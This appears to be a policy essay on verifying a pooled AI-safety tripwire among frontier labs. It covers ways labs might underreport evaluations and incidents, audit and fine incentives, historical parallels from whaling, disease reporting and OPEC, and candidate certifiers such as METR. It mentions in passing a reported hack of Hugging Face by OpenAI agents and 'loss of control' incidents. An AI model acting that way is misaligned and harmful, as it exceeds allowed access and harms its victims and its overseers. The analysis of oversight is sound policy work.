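Labs can underreport most easily through their choice of test. Suppose they agree to act when a model answers half the questions on a biology exam correctly, but don't say which exam. A lab whose model scores 70% on one exam and 45% on another can report 45%. Labs can exploit pretraining loss in a similar way, since it depends on the text used to measure it. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (2026) argues that this is a general weakness of AI oversight, because the tests come from the same competitive industry as the models.

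A lab can also underreport by putting little effort into elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability, for instance by giving it tools or several attempts. If a model solves a task 20% of the time on one attempt, and the attempts are independent, it will solve the task at least once in ten attempts 89% of the time. Both figures are accurate, but a lab near a threshold would prefer to report the lower one.

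Narrow definitions can keep incidents out of the count. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California officials said the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI agents, disclosed in July 2026, did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the law counts loss of control of a model only if it causes death or bodily injury. Labs that used the same definition could report zero incidents for a quarter in which incidents had alarmed the whole industry.

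Late reports can move incidents into another period. SB 53 usually gives labs 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Suppose labs must stop if together they have more than ten incidents in a quarter, and they have 12 in the first quarter. If three of these happen in late March and the labs report them in April, the first quarter's total is only nine. The labs can prevent this by counting each incident in the quarter when it happened and correcting earlier totals. That doesn't help if a lab investigates slowly to delay discovering an incident.

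Finally, a lab can move work out of the measured category by relabeling it or by giving it to a company outside the scheme. Japan seems to have used outsiders this way in whaling. In the 1960s and 1970s it ran joint operations with countries outside the International Whaling Commission, and all the meat and oil went to Japan, according to Ivashchenko and Clapham's *Too Much Is Never Enough*. To limit this kind of evasion, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to consider whether people other than the developer can verify the definitions when it recommends changes to whom the law covers (California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*).

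### What a hidden unit is worth

In the example of the five labs, where a stoppage costs each lab $40 million, one more unit of risky work well below the threshold costs a lab $0.2 million in expected losses. A lab that does the work but hides it saves that amount. If s is that saving, a is the chance that an audit finds the hidden unit, and F is the fine for it, honesty pays when

F > s / a.

With a 10% chance of an audit that finds everything, a fine of just over $2 million is enough to deter a lab from hiding one unit. If auditors find only half of what labs hide, the fine has to double. It also has to grow with the amount hidden, because under a flat fine of $2 million, a lab that hid ten units would save about $2 million and expect to pay only $0.2 million.

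The saving rises steeply near the threshold, especially if the indicator is precise.

| Situation | Effect of one unit on the chance of a crossing | Saved by hiding it | Fine needed with a 10% audit chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units below the threshold, noise of 10 units | 0.5 points | $0.2 million | $2 million |
| At the threshold, noise of 10 units | 4 points | $1.6 million | $16 million |
| At the threshold, noise of 2 units | 20 points | $8 million | $80 million |

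Precise measurement reduces free riding, but it also makes developers much more tempted to hide the last few units before the threshold is crossed. A scheme that invests in better indicators therefore also needs stronger audits.

Existing fines vary widely. Under SB 53, a large developer that makes materially false statements about its compliance or fails to report an incident faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review. With a 10% chance of an audit, the expected penalty is at most $0.1 million, half of what a lab saves by hiding a unit even when the total is far from the threshold. Near the threshold, a $1 million penalty would not deter even a lab that was certain to be caught. The European Union can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving regulators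 misleading information. For a lab with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million, far more than the $80 million in the example.

Rival labs are unlikely to police each other. When one lab hides a unit near the threshold, each of the other four also saves $8 million, because a stoppage becomes less likely for them too. In the lysine cartel, by contrast, a company that hid sales took customers from the others. A lab that merely suspected some undercounting would have little reason to speak up, though it might object if it feared the danger itself or if the hidden work was helping a competitor overtake it.

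### Labs that overstate

A lab that has fallen behind might want a stoppage. Suppose it would lose $10 million while stopped but gain $30 million from halting the leaders, for a net gain of $20 million. If reporting one invented incident raises the chance of crossing the threshold by 20 points, the false report is worth 0.2 × $20 million = $4 million to that lab. With a 10% chance of an audit, the fine would have to exceed $40 million to deter it.

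Overstatement is easier to catch than concealment, because auditors can ask for the logs behind every incident a lab reports but don't know where to look for the ones it leaves out. Counting only verified incidents would remove most of the temptation to overstate, but it would not stop a lab from loosening its own controls until it had real incidents to report.

Soviet whalers sometimes overstated their catches of legal species. In the Antarctic, they reported 52,931 fin whales but killed 44,960. The historian Kurkpatrick Dorsey suggested that this could have used up the shared limit sooner and closed the season for everyone else, leaving the Soviet fleets to hunt alone. Ivashchenko and Clapham doubt it, since a quick look at the data suggests that the overstatement was too small to shorten a season. *Soviet catches of whales in the North Pacific* explains some of the overreporting in that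 ocean more simply, as camouflage for catches of illegal species.

### Soviet whaling

The weekly reports used to close the Antarctic whaling season near its limit depended on each country's honesty. From 1948, the Soviet Union systematically falsified its reports. Ivashchenko and Clapham estimate that its fleets killed 534,119 whales worldwide and did not report 178,726 of them, about one in three. The worst falsification was in the Antarctic.

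| Species, Antarctic, 1946–86 | Reported | Killed |
|---|---|---|
| Humpback | 2,710 | 48,721 |
| Blue, including pygmy blue | 3,651 | 13,035 |
| Southern right | 4 | 3,368 |
| Sei | 33,001 | 59,327 |
| Minke | 17,079 | 49,905 |
| Sperm | 74,834 | 116,147 |
| Fin | 52,931 | 44,960 |
| All species | 185,768 | 338,336 |

Two fleets took about 25,000 humpbacks in the two seasons from 1959 to 1961, and whaling stations in Australia and New Zealand then had to close for lack of whales. The Soviet Union had agreed to take 20% of the shared limit for 1962–63, but its fleets took almost 34% of the Antarctic catch that season.

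Crews had strong incentives to break the rules. They earned bonuses of 25% to 60% of their salaries for meeting production targets, and officials often set the next year's target at the level the crews had just reached. Soviet inspectors sailed with the fleets, but they answered to the same government that set the targets. In 1968, inspectors on one fleet issued such strict warnings that it caught nothing for three days. But Moscow also told the inspectors to work with the captains to meet the target, and the crews went on killing undersized whales and nursing mothers.

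Other countries had plenty of clues that the Soviet Union was misreporting its catch. Scientists had fired numbered tags into whales to track them, and Soviet fleets returned two tags from humpbacks but reported finding them in a sperm whale and a fin whale. Every other country's catch for a given effort was falling steadily, while the Soviet figures, in the words of the scientist Sidney Holt, were "all over the place." Holt and his colleagues left most of the Soviet figures out of their analysis. At meetings in Norway, Norwegian whalers accused the Soviet Union of cheating, but nobody raised the charge formally at the Commission, for fear that the Soviet Union would walk out. The whaling convention also had no procedure for reporting another country's violations.

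The false reports came to light only after the Soviet Union collapsed. In 1993, Alexei Yablokov, a science adviser to Boris Yeltsin, told the American biologist Robert Brownell about them, and former Soviet whaling biologists then helped reconstruct the true catches, according to ODU Magazine. Yablokov revealed the false reports in print in 1994, seven years after Soviet whaling ended.

Norway proposed placing international observers on the ships in 1954, but the scheme didn't start until 1972. The Soviet Union repeatedly delayed it, for example by demanding a new division of the catch first. A secret Soviet report from 1961 put the share of the country's Antarctic catches that broke the rules at 60%, and predicted that international inspection would end the violations.

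Large-scale illegal catches stopped once the observers arrived, though the separate limits for each species that the Commission introduced in the Antarctic that year may also have helped. Japanese data also suggest that observers mattered. Clapham and Ivashchenko found in *Stretching the truth* that females longer than 11.5 meters, about the legal minimum, fell to 9.1% of Japan's sperm whale catch after 1971. Before that, Japanese fleets had reported implausibly many. In part of August 1969, they claimed 30 times as many legal-sized females as a Soviet fleet hunting in the same area, according to PBS's *Study suggests Japan falsified whale hunting data during the 1960s*.

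But the observers didn't end the cheating. The Soviet Union and Japan put observers on each other's ships while the Soviet Union was selling whale meat to Japan. Hakai Magazine's *Industrial Whaling of the 20th Century Was Worse Than We Thought* describes crews and observers agreeing to record three undersized whales as two larger ones.

### Why countries hide outbreaks

A government that finds a dangerous disease faces a similar choice. Reporting the disease can bring help, but it can also lead other countries to ban its travelers and goods.

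In November 2002, health officials in the Chinese province of Guangdong told Beijing about a cluster of unusual pneumonia cases, the first known cases of SARS. China did not report the outbreak to the World Health Organization (WHO) until February 2003, after rumors had reached the agency. Later that month, a doctor from Guangdong spent one night in a Hong Kong hotel and infected at least 16 other people, some of whom carried the disease to Canada, Singapore and Vietnam (Malani and Laxminarayan 2007, *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks*). By May, SARS had infected 8,000 people in 32 countries, according to Resources' *The right combination of carrots and sticks*, and about 800 died.

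Beijing continued to understate its own cases until April, when Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon, told journalists that one hospital had 60 SARS patients. The health ministry had admitted to 12 in the whole city. Within two weeks, the government had dismissed the health minister and raised Beijing's official count from 37 to 339.

China had not broken any treaty by keeping quiet, because the International Health Regulations then covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. The revised regulations, in force since 2007, cover any event that might become an international emergency. A country must assess urgent events within 48 hours and notify the WHO within 24 hours of that assessment. If the WHO hears of an outbreak from someone else, the country must give a first reply within 24 hours. Countries that restrict travel or trade beyond the WHO's advice must explain why within 48 hours.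 The regulations contain no penalties for breaking these rules.

On November 24, 2021, South Africa reported a new variant of the COVID-19 virus, later named Omicron, as the regulations require. Britain announced a ban on flights from six southern African countries the next day, and the European Union, the United States and many others soon followed, against the WHO's advice. South Africa's government complained that other countries were punishing it for detecting the variant quickly. The bans fell on the country that had looked hardest for new variants, although Dutch scientists later found Omicron in samples taken in the Netherlands before South Africa's report.

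A collective tripwire avoids part of this problem, because crossing it stops every lab, not just the one that reported. But customers and investors might still punish a lab that reported many incidents. Publishing only the total would protect such a lab but make false reports harder to spot.

*Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (Malani and Laxminarayan, 2011) uses a game to model whether a government will report an outbreak when its evidence is private and imperfect. Suppose that reporting would cost the government 10 in lost trade and bring medical help worth 4, for a net loss of 6. If it stays silent, there is a 30% chance of an epidemic that costs it 15, for an expected loss of 4.5, so it doesn't report. It would report if it were offered extra help worth 2, because the loss from reporting would fall to 4. It would also report if other governments restricted trade with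 countries they suspected of hiding outbreaks, and this raised the expected loss from silence by 2, to 6.5.

Sanctions can therefore encourage honesty if they target suspicious failures to report. The model also implies that better detection doesn't necessarily increase disclosure, because trading partners may respond more harshly to a more reliable report. This argues for extra audits of any lab whose reported count is implausibly low for the number of agents it runs.

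Some evidence suggests that governments respond to these incentives. Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani (2014), in *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks*, studied whether 54 African countries reported any meningitis cases each year. After an outbreak during the 1987 pilgrimage to Mecca, Saudi Arabia began requiring pilgrims to be vaccinated, and countries had reason to fear that reporting cases would draw attention to their citizens. The share of countries reporting then fell by about 5 percentage points a year relative to the earlier trend. In 1996, an international program began supplying subsidized vaccine to countries that could show their weekly cases had passed an epidemic threshold. The share then rose by about 6 points a year relative to the same trend.

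Measles reporting didn't change in a similar way, so a general change in health systems is a less likely explanation. But the fall in meningitis reporting was only marginally significant when measured against measles reporting. Laxminarayan and colleagues also caution that an observational study can't prove causation, and that the WHO standardized meningitis reporting at about the time the vaccine program began.

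The countries that stopped reporting mostly had few earlier cases, so they could plausibly claim to have none. Countries in the "meningitis belt," where epidemics are common, mostly kept reporting. Labs with few past incidents could also plausibly claim to have no new ones, so auditors shouldn't check only the labs with the worst records.

### Random audits

Audits are the most direct remedy, and their frequency can vary. If the law capped the fine at $20 million per hidden unit, auditors would need to catch only 1% of hidden units when the total was far below the threshold, but 40% when the total was close and hiding a unit saved $8 million. A scheme could save money by auditing lightly when the total is far below the threshold and checking almost everything when it is close.

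No law yet requires random audits of frontier labs. California has taken first steps toward them with SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organizations to assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) presents mandatory independent testing and wider incident reporting as recommendations, so neither is law. EU regulators can demand documents from developers and test models themselves, but they don't have to do so at random or on a schedule. Outside reviews such as METR's at Anthropic have depended on the lab's consent.

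Auditors also need a legal reporting duty to check developers against. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws that cover incident reporting. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) reports that, as of September, there was no general federal duty to disclose dangerous model behavior. Public companies must disclose within four business days any cybersecurity incident that matters to investors, but a lab that finds alarming behavior in testing may not have to tell anyone. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that transparency alone is no longer enough.

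### Data that don't pass through the lab

Some incidents leave traces outside the developer. The victim of a hack has its own logs, and cloud companies know how many chips they rent out. Merken and Scarcella note that after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack, outside researchers found further incidents that allegedly involved agents linked to the company. Public health agencies use news reports and local rumors in the same way, and Malani and Laxminarayan conclude that this informal surveillance is less likely than other measures to discourage governments from reporting.

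Comparing two incomplete lists can also show roughly how many incidents both miss. Suppose a lab reports 12 incidents and outsiders independently find eight, of which four are also on the lab's list. This overlap suggests that the lab reports about half of its incidents, so the true number is probably around 12 × 8 / 4 = 24. Biologists have used this method, called capture-recapture, with DNA from market products to estimate how many whales enter trade. It works poorly if the same incidents are easy for everyone to find. The estimate for a lab would usually be too low, because labs have most reason to admit the incidents that outsiders notice.

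SB 53 lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to the state, which gives victims and rival labs a reporting channel that the whaling convention lacked. But the law's narrow definition of an incident applies to their reports too.

### Whistleblowers

Employees can reveal what auditors would miss. Suppose 20 people know that their lab has hidden a unit, and each has a 2% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 - 0.98^20 = 33%. Combined with a 10% chance of detection by audit, this raises the chance of detection from 10% to 40%, and the fine needed near the threshold falls from $80 million to $20 million. Even a small chance that each employee will report can therefore deter underreporting more than a large increase in audits.

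SB 53 protects any employee who reports a violation of the law, such as an unreported incident or a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. It also protects employees who report that a large developer failed to follow its own published safety framework. If a lab included its duties under a collective tripwire in its framework, an employee who revealed underreporting would probably be protected, even if the tripwire were only a private agreement.

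The protections are much weaker for dangers that break no law. Only employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents are protected when they report these dangers, and the danger must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. Contractors, who often test models for dangerous abilities, have no protection under the law. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, though LawAI notes that an employee can also sue for damages.

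Employees may have far more than that to lose. In 2024, the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company, which backed down after press coverage. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites his case in support of a federal bill from Senator Chuck Grassley that would protect AI workers who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if it breaks no law. A version proposed in June as an amendment to the annual defense bill would include contractors. Neither had passed as of August. In the EU, whistleblower rules that also protect contractors have applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

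### Leniency and help for those who report

A reduced fine for confessing can give a lab that has already hidden something a reason to come forward. Suppose the full fine is $4 million and the chance of an audit is 10%, so a lab with one hidden unit expects to pay $0.4 million. If the lab confesses, the unit counts toward the total, which costs the lab $0.2 million. It will confess only if the reduced fine is less than the remaining $0.2 million. The offer has to end before auditors choose which labs to check, or every lab could wait to see whether it had been chosen.

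Aviation regulators have long been more lenient with people who report their own mistakes. American pilots can report theirs to a confidential program run by NASA, and their regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation reported within ten days. Accidents and crimes don't qualify. A similar rule for labs could cover incidents they had overlooked, but not those they had concealed.

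SB 53 does not guarantee a lower penalty for a lab that corrects its own report, though such a lab might receive one because penalties depend on the severity of the violation. The law does exempt incident reports from the state's public records law, so a lab can report an incident without immediately telling its customers and competitors.

Practical help could encourage labs to report, as vaccine did for African governments. After a serious incident, a lab might receive help from outside security experts, or fixes that other labs had already developed. Frontier Model Forum members share some information of this kind, but no scheme offers it as a reward for reporting to a pooled count. Help valuable enough to encourage honest reports can also attract exaggerated ones. In *A model of reporting and controlling outbreaks by public health agencies*, Saak and Hennessy (2016) point out that local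 health agencies may request help strategically when there isn't enough for everyone. Labs would therefore need to show the logs of an incident before receiving help with it.

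## Who certifies that the threshold has been crossed

An auditor can see a lab's true figures and still disagree with the lab about whether they pass a threshold. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 said that AI had sped up the company's research by less than a factor of 2. A private version, which outsiders could read only with the company's permission, was less certain. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2 and that the company considered a higher one plausible. METR read the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

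METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The disagreement had limited consequences because the threshold binds only Anthropic, and Anthropic decides whether it has been crossed. Under a collective tripwire, a gap as small as the one between 1.97 and 2 could determine whether five companies had to stop work, so someone would need the final say on whether the threshold had been crossed.

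### Four separate jobs

Certification involves collecting the labs' figures, verifying them, declaring a crossing and declaring its end. Existing schemes divide these four jobs in different ways.

| Scheme | Who collects the data | Who verifies them | Who declares a crossing | Who declares its end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic whaling limit | Each expedition | Inspectors from the ship's own country | Bureau of International Whaling Statistics in Norway | Nobody; the limit resets each season |
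| German emergency brake | Local health offices | National public health institute | Nobody; the law sets a formula | Nobody; the law sets a formula |
| WHO health emergency | National governments | WHO staff | WHO's Director-General | WHO's Director-General |
| Anthropic's early warning threshold | Anthropic | Anthropic, with reviews by METR | Anthropic | Anthropic |

An office can collect figures with a common form and good security, but verifying them takes technical skill and access to a lab's logs. Declaring that the threshold has been crossed mostly takes authority and enough independence from the labs to use it. An evaluator who works with a lab's staff every day is well placed to check their figures but may find it hard to stop their work.

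### Automatic and discretionary declarations

With an automatic declaration, the crossing takes effect as soon as the verified figure passes the threshold, as it did with Germany's emergency brake. Labs would have nobody to lobby and would know the exact threshold in advance. That matters because the groups Barrett and Dannenberg studied cooperated well when the threshold was known and failed when it was very uncertain. A panel that might declare a crossing at eight incidents or at fifteen would recreate some of that uncertainty.

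But a formula can't detect a counting error or a change in monitoring, and it leaves out any danger the indicator doesn't cover. A certifier with discretion can handle these cases better, but can also use that discretion to avoid an unwelcome decision.

People also bend rules that are meant to be automatic. In 2009, the WHO had a six-level scale for flu pandemics, and the top level depended on how widely a virus was spreading, regardless of how severe it was. When swine flu seemed close to meeting that criterion in May, several governments, including Britain and Japan, urged the WHO to consider how mild most cases were. The WHO moved to the top level on June 11, which activated vaccine contracts that some governments had signed in advance. The pandemic turned out milder than feared, critics accused the WHO of exaggerating it, and the agency replaced the scale in 2013.

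In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the thezvi newsletter, expects AI labs to behave similarly. If a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, he expects the lab to change the threshold or find another way to ignore the crossing. He also expects labs to treat an obviously dangerous model as if it had crossed, even when it technically hasn't. He would prefer that they honor thresholds even when a crossing seems not to count. For a collective tripwire, that means members should be able to change the threshold only for future periods, and never after seeing a figure that passes it.

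### How the WHO declares an emergency

The WHO has the best-known discretionary system. The International Health Regulations define a public health emergency of international concern as an extraordinary event that endangers other countries through the spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. The definition sets no numerical threshold. The Director-General decides whether an event qualifies after hearing non-binding advice from an Emergency Committee of outside experts.

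The earlier step of notifying the WHO is closer to automatic. National officials assess whether the event has a serious impact, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it could well spread abroad, and whether it could well lead to travel or trade restrictions. If the answer to at least two of these four questions is yes, the country must notify the WHO.

The West African Ebola epidemic showed how slowly officials can act when declaring an emergency is left to their discretion. The WHO announced Guinea's outbreak on March 23, 2014, and Doctors Without Borders called the epidemic out of control in June. But the WHO didn't convene an Emergency Committee until August 6. It declared an emergency on August 8, 138 days after announcing the outbreak, when nearly 1,000 people had died. Internal emails published by the Associated Press in 2015 show that WHO officials worried in early June that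 a declaration would anger the affected countries and harm their economies. An outside review in 2015 criticized the delay and recommended an intermediate level of alert.

No committee met during those months. Labs could avoid this by requiring their panel to meet whenever the total passes a set number, even if nobody thinks a meeting is needed.

For COVID-19, the committee met early, on January 22 and 23, 2020, but it was divided, partly because few cases had appeared outside China. Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus decided to wait. The WHO knew of 584 cases then and 7,834 when the committee met again on January 30, although some of the increase came from more testing. This time almost all the members favored a declaration, and Tedros made one the same day. An independent panel concluded in 2021 that he could have done so on January 22. It also found that many governments did little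 until March, when Tedros began to call the outbreak a pandemic, a word with no legal force under the regulations.

Mpox, a viral disease that causes a painful rash, produced the opposite dispute. The committee advised against declaring an emergency in June 2022, and at its second meeting, on July 21, nine members opposed a declaration and six supported it. Tedros declared an emergency anyway on July 23, by which time 75 countries and territories had reported more than 16,000 cases. No Director-General had declared an emergency against a committee's majority before. Opponents pointed out that the disease was rarely fatal and had mostly stayed among men who have sex with men, who might face stigma. A single decision-maker can break a deadlock, but the decision then depends heavily on who that person is and which governments he or she can risk offending.

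In 2024, WHO members added a higher level, the pandemic emergency, which took effect in September 2025. It applies to an infectious disease that is spreading widely within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so. The disease must also threaten to overwhelm their health systems and cause major social or economic disruption, and must require a faster and broader international response. Reviewers had asked for a lower level so that the WHO could act before it was certain. The new level clarifies the most serious declarations, but the first declaration won't come any earlier. The amendments don't bind the United States because it rejected them.

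Ending an emergency can also be difficult. Its temporary recommendations expire after three months unless the Director-General extends them, which forces a regular review. Even so, the polio emergency declared in May 2014 was still in force at the end of 2025.

### OPEC's outside estimates

The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) sets oil production targets for its members. Members could appear compliant by underreporting their production. OPEC therefore publishes two figures for each country, one from its government and one averaged from several outside sources, and judges compliance by the outside figure. The sources are mostly trade publications and consultancies, which draw on tanker movements and industry contacts.

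A member can also gain by overstating its output. Iraq put its output in September 2016 at about 4.8 million barrels a day, while the outside sources put it at about 4.5 million. OPEC was about to agree on cuts from each member's current level, so a higher starting figure would have let Iraq keep producing more. Iraq objected strongly to the outside estimates, but the November agreement used them, setting Iraq's baseline at 4.561 million barrels a day and its target at 4.351 million.

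Averaging limits the damage from one bad source. If one of six is wrong by 300,000 barrels a day, the average is off by only 50,000. However, OPEC and its partners choose the sources. In 2022 they dropped the International Energy Agency, which advises oil-consuming countries, and in 2025 they dropped the US government's energy statistics agency. A group of labs that could replace its estimators at will could influence the figures in a similar way, so it should fix the list for several years at a time.

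Outsiders can estimate how many chips a lab has from purchases, power use and satellite images of data centers, but they can't estimate most of what happens inside the lab, including incidents it never disclosed. OPEC's approach would therefore work for computing power but not for the other main indicators.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to pay a verifier comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where many factories had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their pollution. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who knew that an unwelcome report might mean losing the client. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement, and published the results in 2013.

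The researchers randomly put about half of 473 factories under new rules for two years. They assigned auditors to these factories at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians checked some of the auditors' measurements by repeating them soon afterward. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported suspiciously many readings just below the legal limit. For soot and other particles, they reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report a factory as compliant when it wasn't. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more honestly at the factories where the new rules applied, so the incentives mattered more than the auditors' characters.

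The factories also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the others. The largest reductions came from the worst polluters, which were most at risk of being punished by the regulator. The trial changed several things at once, so their individual effects cannot be separated. The results also depended on a regulator with the power to punish violations, which AI auditors currently lack in most places.

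Labs could copy most of this design. If a lottery assigned one of four qualified teams to each lab every year, a team would have only a one-in-four chance of returning to the same lab, so it would have little reason to please that lab. A different team could recheck a fifth of each team's findings. The main obstacle is the small number of qualified teams.

### Embedded evaluators

Amodei proposed in September 2026 that every frontier lab give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. The evaluators would check whether the lab kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. He cited the banking supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, and immediately committed Anthropic to the idea.

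Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had begun receiving this access and that METR would publish its results. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings. METR may still disclose that it made redactions and whether its conclusions depended on the redacted material.

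OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16, including METR and Apollo Research, which both test AI models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but finds that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September.

METR is probably the closest thing the industry has to a shared verifier. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same month. METR (2025) had already set a goal of regularly assessing whether the industry "in aggregate" poses a serious near-term risk of losing control of AI. Nobody has attached an obligation to these assessments, but they cover several labs at once, which a collective tripwire would require.

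METR is partly independent of AI companies. It takes no money from them and can't accept donations from their employees, but it uses large amounts of free computing credit from them. METR has also acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of them. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, partly because it has too few people and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The staffing problem may ease, since METR reported in its *Updates* in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. The *Updates* also describe two security incidents in 2026, though METR believes that no sensitive information was accessed. A body that held every lab's figures would be a more attractive target for attackers.

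The evaluators' reports also need to reach people who can act on them. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least quarterly, and clear procedures for escalating concerns. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may not achieve much if its findings have little influence on labs' decisions.

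In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might undermine human control, and that companies' claims are too vague for anyone to verify cleanly. She therefore wants evaluators to focus on producing evidence and to publish as much of it as they can, which would also let outsiders judge the evaluators. These problems with measurement and verification are a good reason to base a first tripwire on something people can count, such as chip-hours or well-defined incidents. If the indicator were a general judgment about risk, whoever verified it would also be deciding whether the threshold had been crossed.

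### Whether the industry can police itself

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that embedded evaluation doesn't work without state power. Bank supervisors are inside banks because governments require it and can impose heavy fines. Karpf also argues that evaluators skilled enough to work at Anthropic would eventually apply for jobs there if they earned a fifth as much as its employees, and that if they earned the same, the money would come from people invested in the company. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's misleading accounts before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

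Part of Amodei's reply is that he doesn't want the industry to police itself. In September he asked governments to require embedded evaluators at other labs, and in November he included them, along with testing and auditing, in an outline for legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also quotes him as saying that a federal law should mostly set a minimum that states can exceed, and that complying with it should not protect companies from lawsuits.

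METR's record also counts against the claim that Anthropic has captured it. In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR then publicly disputed the August threshold, after Anthropic had given it even more access. The comparison with Arthur Andersen also fits METR less well than it fits a conventional auditor. Enron paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for non-audit work, while METR takes no fees from labs.

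But Karpf is right about the power to declare a crossing. METR's disagreement with Anthropic didn't oblige the company to do anything, and embedded evaluators at other companies couldn't compel action either unless a law or contract gave them that power. An evaluator working under a voluntary arrangement can report honestly whether a threshold has been crossed, but a lab under pressure can overrule it or end the arrangement.

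### Auditors under Illinois law

Illinois has gone furthest in requiring outside review. SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers starting in 2028. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) identifies the state as the first to impose this requirement.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives auditors access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents a lab publishes. The lab can require auditors to read the material on its premises and restrict their note-taking. The auditor and the lab may not have a financial interest in each other, and the lab can't make payment depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the audit, the lab must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state attorney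 general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

But the lab still chooses and pays its auditor, just as Gujarat's factories did under the old rules. The ban on tying the auditor's pay to the result doesn't stop a lab from hiring a different auditor the next year. The act doesn't require random assignment or repeat checks. An annual audit would also be far too slow to certify a crossing.

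The auditors also check whether a lab has complied with the law, including the requirement to follow its own safety framework. They don't certify a pooled figure, but labs could add to their frameworks a duty to submit accurate figures to a collective tripwire. An Illinois auditor would then have to consider whether a lab had done so, and the attorney general could penalize a failure.

### Government institutes, an international panel and a joint auditor

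Government AI institutes have public money and can handle classified information, which helps them assess dangers such as biological weapons. The British and American institutes mostly rely on labs' cooperation, whereas the EU's AI Office can compel it. Governments can also get access to models late. Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work* reports that an unpublished White House testing framework encourages companies not to share a model with the government until it is as close to release as possible. A certifier that saw only nearly finished models would miss most of what a lab does internally. The framework also exempts models whose weights anyone can download.

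An international panel could have the widest reach. The United Nations created a 40-member scientific panel on AI in 2025, but its task is to summarize existing research, and it has no right to inspect labs. It might eventually declare that a threshold has been crossed, using data that others had verified. Governments would then have to agree on its members, and a panel with members from rival powers could easily deadlock.

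Labs could instead hire an auditor together, as in the mutual auditor version of coordinated pausing, or as some cartels did with AC-Treuhand. A contract could give the auditor the same access to every lab, in any country. The auditor would be most independent if the labs paid several years' fees in advance into a common fund and no single lab could dismiss it. It would still depend on the labs as a group, and all of them might prefer not to be told that they had to stop.

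| Candidate | Access | Independence | Legal power | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Deep at Anthropic, narrower at OpenAI | No company funding for METR, but free credits and social ties | None; labs can end the arrangement | A few willing labs |
| Government institutes | Mostly voluntary in the US and UK, enforceable in the EU | Public funding, with political pressure | Strong in the EU, weak elsewhere | Usually one jurisdiction |
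| Illinois auditors | Broad, from 2028 | No shared financial interest, but the lab chooses and pays | Audits are compulsory; only the attorney general can seek penalties | Large developers covered by state law, one at a time |
| International panel | None so far | Depends on how governments choose members | None so far | Potentially worldwide |
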